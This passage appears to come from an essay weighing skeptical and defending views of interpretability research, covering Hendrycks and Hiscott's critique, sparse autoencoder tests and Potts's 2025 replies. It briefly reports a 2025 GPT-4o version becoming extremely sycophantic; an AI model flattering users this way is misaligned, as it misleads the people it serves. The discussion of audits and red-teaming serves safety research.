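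In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott say they would bet against it. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following single molecules. They doubt that anyone can summarise a model whose weights can take up terabytes in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also argue that a decade of work has produced almost nothing of lasting value, citing examples such as heat maps, BERT's neurons and sparse autoencoders.

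The synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders support the critics' point about unusual cases, since most dictionaries missed nearly all the rare features. But the critics' account of the record is too negative. Some heat maps do depend on what the network learned, and the explanation of modular addition has passed most of its tests, although it concerns a tiny network. The critics recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, and using them to control the model. That may well be more practical, but it relies on directions in the activations, so it needs the same controls as any other steering or patching experiment.

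Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several objections of this kind. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are deterministic systems that people built and can inspect completely. Potts also disputes the claim that the research never improves models, citing examples such as a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that helped its inventors build a better one. These examples show that studying a network can be useful, but not that the resulting explanations were complete.

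Potts finds the objection about safety hardest to answer. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using circuits or features. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 came later and is closer to the success Potts was looking for. If a career depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and would fund interpretability as a long-term investment for when those tests stop being enough.
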